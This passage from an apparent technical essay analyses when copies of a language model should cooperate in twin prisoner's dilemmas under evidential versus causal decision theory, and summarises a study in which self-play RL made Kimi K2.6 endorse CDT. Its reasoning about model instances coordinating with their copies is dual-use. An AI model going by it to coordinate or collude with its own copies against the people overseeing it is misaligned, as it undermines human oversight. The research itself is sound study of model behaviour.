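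Some of the study's prompts raised the temptation payoff T from 2 to 10. With the other payoffs unchanged, g is 1 + 8μ, and the threshold now depends on how likely the twin was to cooperate in the first place. It is 0.64 if μ is 0.1, 0.83 if μ is 0.5, and 0.89 if μ is 0.9. An instance that already expects its twin to cooperate has more to gain by exploiting it. (Mutual cooperation isn't even the best result for the pair in this version, since a defector and a cooperator earn 9 points between them and two cooperators earn only 2.)

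The same footnote gives a rule for players who aren't identical. In the notation for different prompts, write g₁ for the value of g at the instance's own average μ₁, and g₂ for its value at the twin's average μ₂. EDT then recommends cooperating when

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{\mu_1(1-\mu_1)} > \frac{g_2}{R-P+g_1}.$$

The left side is ρ for different prompts. With the payoffs in the table above, g₁ and g₂ are both 1 and the threshold stays at 1/2. The instance whose twin ran at a lower temperature had a ρ of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it should defect. With a temptation payoff of 10, the threshold can exceed 1. If the instance's prompt leads to cooperation 20% of the time on average and the twin's does so 80% of the time, the threshold is 7.4/3.6, or about 2.1. No correlation can be that high, so EDT recommends defecting however closely the two prompts are linked.

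### A thousand dollars against a million

Much weaker evidence is enough when the gain from defecting is small. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) uses payoffs of this kind to connect the dilemma with Newcomb's problem. In his version, two separated prisoners may each take a thousand dollars from a transparent box, and each receives a million if the other leaves his thousand.

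| | Twin cooperates (leaves the thousand) | Twin defects (takes it) |
|---|---|---|
| Instance cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Instance defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Now g is $1,000 for every μ and R − P is $999,000, so the threshold is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. An instance with a uniform prior that has seen n outputs has a ρ of 1/(n + 3). It should cooperate if it has seen fewer than 997 outputs and defect if it has seen more. At 997, the two options are equal.

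| What the instance starts with | ρ | Advantage of cooperating, in points | Advantage of cooperating, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point prior, no record | 1 | 1 | 999,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, no record | 1/2 | 0 | 499,000 |
| Uniform prior, no record | 1/3 | −0.33 | 332,333 |
| Uniform prior, 20 outputs | 1/23 | −0.91 | 42,478 |
| Uniform prior, 997 outputs | 1/1,000 | −0.998 | 0 |
| Uniform prior, 1,000 outputs | 1/1,003 | −0.998 | −3 |
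| Knows θ | 0 | −1 | −1,000 |

In the dollar game, EDT recommends cooperating by a wide margin under all three default priors, so the choice among them doesn't matter. An instance that cooperates when ρ is 0 loses $1,000 in expectation, while one that defects when ρ is 1/3 loses more than $300,000. EDT therefore recommends cooperating whenever the instance gives a shared seed a probability above one in a thousand, however long the record is.

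Lewis reached the same threshold with a different argument. His game differs from Newcomb's problem only in that each prisoner's million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis argues that Newcomb's problem requires only some process that the agent can't affect and that could have served as a prediction. Nobody has to make a prediction, and nothing has to happen in advance. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and observe what it does. The replica can be imperfect, and the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner. Lewis concludes that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

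He then asks how good the replica has to be. His measure, *average estimated reliability*, is the average of two credences: that the replica matches the agent if she takes the thousand, and that it matches her if she leaves it. For twins these are 1 − (1 − ρ)μ and ρ + (1 − ρ)μ. The terms in μ cancel when the two are added, so

$$\text{average reliability} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Lewis writes r for the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and finds that EDT recommends leaving the thousand when average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is equivalent to ρ > r. With r = 0.001, reliability must exceed 0.5005, the figure Lewis gives. He calls this "not a very high standard of reliability", and an instance with a uniform prior and no record has a reliability of 0.667, well above it.

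This measure differs from the chance that the two players make the same choice. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a philosophy paper that builds on Lewis, gives the condition as a more than 0.5005 chance of the same choice. This is correct under the paper's assumption that the chance of a match is the same whichever action the agent takes. It fails for twins with a known θ of 0.1. They make the same choice 82% of the time, because both usually defect, but the average reliability is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5 and ρ is 0, so EDT recommends defecting.

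Lewis notes that the two decision theories agree if the players are "apt to choose at random", since even EDT then recommends taking the thousand. For language models, this holds only if the instance knows θ, the probability it shares with its twin. If θ is unknown, twins that sample their answers at random can still have a ρ of 1/3, hundreds of times the threshold.

He also says that r is somewhat higher if extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot. For someone with $50,000 who values money by the logarithm of her total wealth, a thousand dollars is worth much more if she doesn't also get the million, so g depends on μ again. At μ = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.0034. Starting from a uniform prior, she would switch to defecting after about 290 evenly split outputs instead of 997.

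Every ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma ranks its payoffs in the same order as Lewis's game, but only some have payoffs whose sizes fit his form of m + t, m, t and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overlooks this difference in size when it says that any such dilemma can take that form. The match with Newcomb's problem requires defecting to gain the same amount whether the other player cooperates or defects, as the Kimi study points out, and the version with a temptation of 10 doesn't meet this condition.

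### Caring about the twin, and adding more twins

When the gain from defecting is constant, the game has a simpler description. An instance that cooperates gives up c, and its twin gains b. In the points game c is 1 and b is 2, and in the dollar game c is $1,000 and b is $1,000,000. The threshold for ρ is c/b, so the condition for cooperating is ρb > c.

All of this assumes that the instance cares only about its own payoff. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* notes that even CDT recommends cooperating in Lewis's game to someone who wants the two players to have as much money as possible in total. Partial concern also counts. If the instance values its twin's payoff at a fraction k of its own, cooperating is better when

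$$kb - c + \rho(b - kc) > 0.$$

In the points game with a uniform prior and no record, this requires k to be above 0.2. An instance that values its twin's points a quarter as much as its own should therefore cooperate, although neither its concern for the twin nor the correlation between their actions would be enough alone. Two copies of one model may well share some goals, so the threshold for selfish instances could be too strict for them.

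Now suppose there are N twins, and each one that cooperates gives the instance b. The instance's action moves its credence about every twin by ρ. Expectations add up even when the twins' actions are correlated with each other, so the expected number of cooperating twins is Nρ higher if the instance cooperates. Cooperating is therefore better for a selfish instance when

$$N\rho b > c.$$

In the points game with a uniform prior, an instance with one twin should defect. With two twins, it should cooperate, because cooperating raises the points it expects from them by 2 × 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is more than the cost of 1. Cooperation is harder to justify if the instance has already seen other outputs. After n outputs, it should cooperate only if n + 3 is less than Nb/c, where N is the number of twins, b is the points it gets from each twin that cooperates, and c is the cost of cooperating. With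 a thousand twins, that allows up to 1,996 outputs. The decision depends roughly on the ratio of twins the instance still has to predict to outputs it has already seen.

This only works if each extra twin adds a full b. In a simple public goods game, each player may put 1 point into a pool, and an organiser doubles the total and splits it equally among the players. With a uniform prior, a selfish instance should contribute if it has two twins, is indifferent with three, and should keep its point with four or more. More twins make contributing less attractive here because each contribution is split among more players. In a very large group, the instance expects to get back two thirds of what it puts in.

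### Polls and voting

Voting is the standard example of a choice that very many people make in similar ways. In *An evidential decision theory of turnout*, Grafstein (1991) argued that a person's decision to vote is evidence that others in her political group will vote too, and that the group is large enough to affect the result. His formal model predicts turnout similar to that in real elections.

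A commenter on the Kimi study objects that a follower of EDT won't vote after hearing any news about polls, because polls "screen off most evidence of your personal vote". Once she knows the poll results, her own decision gives her little further evidence. The wiki page *rationality of voting in elections* makes the argument more fully: by election day a voter has seen past results and turnout statistics, and perhaps heard a friend announce a vote. The page compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see inside the million-dollar box before she chooses.

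The formula for ρ makes it possible to check this. Suppose a candidate has ten million supporters, and each must decide whether to vote. One supporter judges all ten million decisions exchangeable, including her own, and starts with a uniform prior over the turnout rate. She then reads a poll in which 1,000 other supporters truthfully said whether they would vote. Her ρ falls from 1/3 to 1/1,003, so the poll has removed 99.7% of what her decision would have told her about any one person. But nearly ten million people weren't in the poll. If she votes, the number of others she should expect to vote is still about

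$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{1{,}003} \approx 10{,}000$$

higher than if she stays at home. The commenter is right that the poll removes most of the evidence, but what remains applies to a very large number of people. The comparison with the visible box fails for the same reason. Looking into the box settles whether the million is there, while the poll leaves more than 99.9% of the supporters' decisions unknown.

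Ten thousand votes can change the outcome only if the race is close. Suppose the opponent will get exactly five million votes, and half of the 1,000 supporters in the poll said they would vote. The candidate's chance of winning is then about 2.5 percentage points higher if the supporter votes than if she doesn't. Under CDT, the only relevant probability is the chance that her own vote decides the election, which is about one in 400,000. If voting costs her $50 in lost work, she should vote under EDT if a win is worth more than about $2,000 to her, and under CDT if it is worth more than about $20 million.

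That large difference disappears for an impartial voter. If she votes, she should also expect about 10,000 other people to give up $50 each, and she has to count their costs as well as everyone's benefits. The correlation multiplies the costs and the benefits by the same factor, so under both EDT and CDT she should vote if a win is worth more than about $20 million to the whole population.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers a voter in a safe state, where polls put the better candidate's share of the vote between 56% and 64% and the chance of winning above 99%. The supporter is in a similar position if 600 of the 1,000 people polled plan to vote and the opponent still gets five million votes. Her decision changes the expected turnout by the same 10,000 but the chance of winning by less than one in a billion. Polls can therefore give a follower of EDT a good reason to stay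 at home only by showing that the race isn't close.

The figure of 10,000 assumes that all ten million supporters are exchangeable with her, so that her own decision is as informative about the unpolled supporters as one more answer to the poll. Dividing the supporters into separate groups reduces the effect less than one might expect. Suppose she belongs to a group of 100,000 whose behaviour is unrelated to everyone else's, and ten of its members were in the poll. Her ρ for the group is 1/13, and her decision still moves its expected turnout by about 7,700. There are fewer people to predict, but the poll also contains less information about them. The effect becomes small only when the group is small, as in a group of 100 with no members in the poll, where her decision moves expected turnout by about 33.

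A more serious problem is that she knows why she is voting. If she votes because of a calculation involving ρ, her vote is mainly evidence about other people who make that calculation, and there are very few of them. The *rationality of voting in elections* page raises a similar worry about people who vote because of an unusual decision theory. The tickle defence may also apply. If noticing her inclination to vote has already brought ρ to 0, multiplying it by ten million still gives 0.

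Ten million runs of one model on one prompt fit the assumption much better than ten million voters do. If one run calculates ρ before it acts, some of the others will too. Suppose an instance with a uniform prior has read 1,000 outputs and doesn't yet know its own inclination. It will receive 2 points from each of ten million unseen twins that cooperates. If it cooperates, it loses 1 point, but its expected payoff from the twins is about 20,000 points higher than if it defects.

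## Whether the shift should count in the choice, and what training rewards

Two people can agree on every credence about the twins and still disagree about what an instance should do. Suppose a developer runs very many twin prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating loses the instance one point and gives its twin two. The model cooperates with probability θ = 0.9 on half of the prompts and θ = 0.1 on the other half. No instance can tell which kind of prompt it has.

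| Prompts | Average score after cooperating | Average score after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| θ = 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| All prompts together | 0.64 | 0.36 |

On each kind of prompt, defectors score exactly one point more than cooperators. Over all prompts, cooperators score more, because 90% of them had a prompt on which the twin would probably cooperate too. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. EDT uses the bottom row of the table and recommends cooperating, because the twin correlation ρ is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 1/2 for these payoffs. CDT uses the two rows above it and recommends defecting.

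### The case for counting ρ in full

A follower of EDT asks what score to expect from each action. Anyone who had to bet on an instance's score, knowing only its action, would use the bottom row, so it seems odd for the instance to plan with other numbers. A follower of CDT that gives its twin an even chance of cooperating calculates an expected score of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, but once it has defected, it should expect only 0.36.

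The argument is strongest when ρ is 1. If two runs at temperature 0 are certain to match, both twins get one point or both get nothing. CDT still recommends defecting, because it compares outcomes in which only one twin defects, and those can't happen.

### The case for ignoring it

Under CDT, the instance uses the same credence about its twin's answer for both options, because nothing it does can affect that answer. Defecting is better by one point whatever that credence is, so the size of ρ makes no difference. A friend who had seen the twin's answer would want the instance to defect whichever answer it was, and the instance can work this out without hearing from her.

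Defenders of CDT say that EDT confuses a sign with a cause. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Refusing a cigarette would be a sign that the lesion is absent, but it would not remove the lesion. David Lewis called acting to get such evidence "managing the news". Similarly, cooperating is a sign of a high θ, but the weights and the prompt fixed θ before the instance wrote anything.

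One reply from defenders of EDT is the tickle defence. A smoker who has already noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing more from choosing to smoke, so EDT permits it. In the case of twins, EDT recommends cooperation only if an instance's action still gives information about its twin's action after the instance has taken account of everything it knows about itself.

The other reply is that twins share much more than an urge. The smoker can imagine her reasoning as separate from the lesion, but θ covers every line of reasoning the model might produce, including its reasoning about whether to count ρ. No part of the instance's deliberation is independent of what it shares with its twin. This makes the correlation harder to dismiss as a side effect, but it doesn't refute CDT, because a causal theorist can accept that the twins share everything and still hold that a choice should be judged by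 what it causes.

The dispute has no practical effect when ρ is below the threshold, because both theories then recommend defecting.

### Choosing θ itself

On another view, the instance should think of itself as deciding what the model does on this prompt. If an argument for cooperating convinces it, the same argument will convince the other runs. It should therefore compare a model that always cooperates (θ = 1) with one that always defects (θ = 0). In the points game, each twin gets one point in the first case and nothing in the second.

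*A Case for Cooperation*, an essay on dependence in the prisoner's dilemma, starts with clones and extends the analysis to players who converge on the same mixed strategy (the same probability of cooperating). Functional decision theory (FDT) has a similar starting point, since it recommends the output of a decision procedure that would be best given that other agents may be running the same procedure. Current models seem to favour FDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named it as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 samples.

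The main objection is that one sampled run doesn't set θ. Suppose someone has measured θ at 0.7. An instance that cooperates hasn't raised it to 1, and its twin will still defect with probability 0.3. At that θ, cooperating has an expected score of 0.4 and defecting has an expected score of 1.4. The instance could reply that its choice reveals θ without changing it. But a single choice reveals only as much about θ as ρ measures, so this reply turns the view into EDT.

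| Game and information | Counting ρ in full | Ignoring ρ | Choosing θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points game, θ known to be 0.7 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Points game, uniform prior, no record | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Lewis's dollar game, uniform prior, no record | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Points game, answers certain to match but not known | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

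Comparing only θ = 1 with θ = 0 can also miss a better option. If the temptation payoff is 10 instead of 2, twins that both cooperate with probability θ expect

$$\theta^2 - \theta(1-\theta) + 10\,\theta(1-\theta) = 9\theta - 8\theta^2$$

points each. This is highest at θ = 9/16, where each expects about 2.5 points, compared with 1 point if both always cooperate. The best policy for the pair is to cooperate about 56% of the time, but an instance can't adopt that policy just by deciding to, and a single answer can't carry it out.

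Choosing θ makes much more sense for a developer, who can change it through training, than for a single run. The view treats a run's one draw as if it determined the whole distribution, which is accurate only when every run gives the same answer.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Game theory has a version of the same disagreement. Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. In this setup, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by disobeying. A player's recommended action can be evidence about the other player's, but the player uses the same updated credence to evaluate both obeying and disobeying.

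*Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2014) applies this test to players who are "independent instances of an identical decision-making agent". An exchangeable equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which, given some hidden variable, the two actions are independent draws from the same distribution. For twins, the hidden variable is θ.

In one of their examples, two women called Alice are picked from a large conference of Alices, and each wins a point if they choose different options. The best symmetric arrangement would have them always disagree, as with the two slips in a hat. But every pair of Alices at the conference would then have to disagree, which is impossible because among any three people choosing between two options, at least two must agree. The only exchangeable equilibrium is for each Alice to pick at random.

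In some games with three actions, exchangeable equilibria have higher payoffs than any symmetric Nash equilibrium (one in which the players randomise independently with the same probabilities). Stein and colleagues prove that in games with two actions, every exchangeable equilibrium is a mixture of symmetric Nash equilibria, so none has a higher payoff than the best of those. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only exchangeable equilibrium is therefore joint defection.

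Lewis's dollar game shows why. If the instance has a uniform prior and is about to cooperate, its credence that its twin cooperates is 2/3, so it expects $666,667 from cooperating. If it defects instead but keeps that credence, it expects $667,667. Defecting gains $1,000 whatever that credence is, so no equilibrium of this kind can include any cooperation. Stein and colleagues note that even their symmetric equilibria have to withstand only one player's deviation, not the same deviation by both.

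Allowing more correlation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) uses the same test to show that correlation can typically improve on a Nash equilibrium in which at least three players randomise, but nobody randomises in the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) changes the test. It defines a dependency equilibrium as a joint distribution over both players' actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff given that the player takes it. An instance that considers switching must therefore also change its credence about the twin from 2/3 to 1/3, which makes defecting in the dollar game worth only $334,333.

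The uniform prior isn't a dependency equilibrium of the dollar game either, because it gives defection a positive probability even though cooperation has the higher expected payoff. An instance that knows it follows EDT should expect to cooperate, so it can't keep a uniform prior over θ.

For both actions to have positive probability, they must have equal expected payoffs, so ρ must be exactly at the threshold. Spohn's prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of the points game with one point added to each. In one family of equilibria that he lists, the probabilities are

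$$P(\text{both cooperate}) = \frac{x(1+x)}{2}, \qquad P(\text{both defect}) = \frac{(1-x)(2-x)}{2},$$

and each of the other two outcomes has probability x(1 − x)/2. Here x is the chance that a given player cooperates, and ρ is 1/2 for every x strictly between 0 and 1. These are the credences that a Beta(x, 1 − x) prior over θ produces, and x = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior.

Joint cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but if both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero and no credence conditional on it is defined. Spohn's definition therefore allows any distribution that is the limit of suitable distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. His proof mixes joint cooperation with a shrinking chance of joint defection, and tiny probabilities for the other two outcomes can be added without changing the limit. For twins, this corresponds to an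 instance that is almost certain that the model always cooperates but slightly suspects that it always defects. However small that suspicion, if the instance were to defect, it would conclude that its twin defects too.

But the model might also approach certainty by cooperating on every prompt except for independent random slips, which become rarer. A defection would then be no evidence about the twin, and defecting would have the higher expected payoff. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so it doesn't settle whether an unexpected defection would come from a habit or a slip. Without that information, an instance can't determine whether cooperating is best.

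Dependency equilibria also rule out very little. Joint defection is one, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) proves that every symmetric prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many others that both players prefer to joint defection. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the concept to players with private information and shows that any improvement for the players over an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. It also shows that dependency equilibria reduce to ordinary ones when actions are independent. Cooperation can therefore be consistent with EDT, but the concept doesn't determine which equilibrium players should expect.

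Spohn now argues that dependency equilibria do not require each player's choice to cause the other's, although they may appear to, because a common cause can make the choices depend on each other without either influencing the other. He had set dependency equilibria aside for 24 years because he doubted that the concept made sense. In a longer paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, he describes himself as a defender of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, yet he argues that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be fully rational. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus later developed the concept in a paper with the same main title, which keeps the assumption that the choices are causally independent but drops the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

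The weights and prompt that two instances of a model share are a common cause of their actions. A causal theorist already accepts that this common cause explains the correlation between the actions, so pointing to it doesn't show that an instance should act on the correlation. Spohn adds that players are free to break their entanglement, and that they defect if they do. It's hard to see how an instance could break it, because the attempt would also be a sample from the distribution it shares with its twin.

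### Training Kimi K2.6 to play against itself

Training can favour one side of this dispute without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested this with reinforcement learning. At each of 70 steps, the researchers took 16 samples from Kimi K2.6 on each of 32 prompts. They scored each sample by the average points it would earn against the other 15 for the same prompt. Training then made samples that scored above the average for their prompt more likely, and those below it less likely.

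If k of the 16 samples cooperate, a defector's total exceeds a cooperator's by

$$k(T-R) + (R-P) + (16-k)(P-S).$$

Every term is positive or zero, so defectors always win. In the points game the sum is 17 for every k, so defectors lead by 17/15, or about 1.13 points per opponent. If all 16 samples take the same action, they all get the average score and nothing changes.

Defectors score higher because all 16 samples have the same θ. The scoring compares cooperators with defectors within one row of the opening table, as an observer who knew θ would. Cooperators in a group with a high θ do well, but defectors in that group do better, and training never credits the cooperators for having cooperative twins. An instance that doesn't know θ can treat its own action as evidence about θ, but that evidence doesn't affect a comparison where θ is fixed.

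The lead is slightly more than one point because no sample plays against itself. For someone who knows how many of the 16 cooperated, two players' actions are like two draws without replacement, so ρ is −1/15. With that value, the earlier formula for the advantage of cooperating gives exactly −17/15.

As training continues, the average score falls. The model averages 0.9 points when it cooperates 90% of the time and 0 when it always defects. One commenter thought this showed that the training algorithm was badly broken. Others replied that each update improves the model's score against a fixed opponent. The average falls because the opponent is another copy of the model and changes along with it.

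### What changed in the model

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. Kimi was also tested on the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a decision theory benchmark. On 24 of them, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed in the other direction. The net change of 22 questions is about 32% of those on which Kimi had originally given an answer that only EDT supports.

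Of the 24 questions, only 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others do too) and 3 were abstract. So the change extended well beyond the game used in training. The change also appears to be more than sampling noise, which should have moved answers in both directions.

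The change in Kimi's answers depended on how the researchers put the question. Before training, Kimi agreed in 0 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. But when they asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperating in such cases, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times both before and after training. Training seems to have made Kimi more likely to endorse CDT without giving it a settled view that CDT applies everywhere.

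Defecting in the training game doesn't by itself show that a model follows CDT. An EDT follower with a uniform prior would also defect there, as would one that had learned its own θ. Training rewards defection whatever reasoning led to it. In the published transcript from the first step, however, Kimi assumed that its twin would match it perfectly. If it usually assumes this, EDT will lead it to cooperate, and the reasoning that leads it to defect will mostly be causal. This could explain why its stated views changed along with its behaviour.

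The researchers used a very simple environment and made design choices that would reveal the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents. Companies could perhaps also override it by training for the views they want. The study does not estimate the size of the effect in production models. It tested one model, and most of its evidence comes from that model's statements about decision theory.

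### An earlier theorem, and other ways to score

The pressure towards defection has a theoretical basis. According to the Kimi study, Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that certain learning agents can converge only to policies characteristic of CDT. The theorem covers value-based agents, which estimate the average reward of each action and favour the better one, if they explore enough. It applies when the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. In the twin dilemma, the policy is θ, which affects the reward through the twin.

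Suppose such an agent currently cooperates 90% of the time. It averages 0.8 points when it cooperates and 1.8 when it defects, so it shifts towards defecting. Defecting is still one point better at any lower θ, so the agent can't settle until it cooperates only to explore. Kimi's training adjusts the probabilities of outputs directly instead of estimating a value for each action, so the theorem as summarised doesn't cover it. But Kimi's training also compares the actions at a fixed θ.

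Commenters on the study suggested ways to let θ vary within the comparison. A developer could slightly change the model's weights for each sample and pair the sample with a twin that has the same changed weights. Cooperators would then tend to come from more cooperative versions, so their twins would also be more likely to cooperate. In the points game, cooperators would outscore defectors on average if the changes varied θ enough to bring ρ above 1/2. A developer who instead scored each version by how well its copies do against each other would always favour the more cooperative version, because each version's average score in the points game equals its θ.

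Rewarding a team's total score changes the incentive more simply. If each sample receives the sum of its own points and its twin's, each gets 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. Cooperating adds one point whatever the twin does, so CDT recommends it too, and training at a fixed θ reinforces it. Training has to compare different teams, because if all 16 samples shared a single total, none would score above average and training would change nothing.

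Team scoring doesn't always produce full cooperation. With a temptation payoff of 10, two cooperators get 2 points in total, a mixed pair gets 9, and two defectors get 0. The expected team total is therefore 2θ + 9(1 − θ) if a sample cooperates and 9θ if it defects. These are equal at θ = 9/16, and training pushes θ towards that value from either side. This θ also gives each twin the highest expected score, so training can set the best probability here, although a single run can't choose it.
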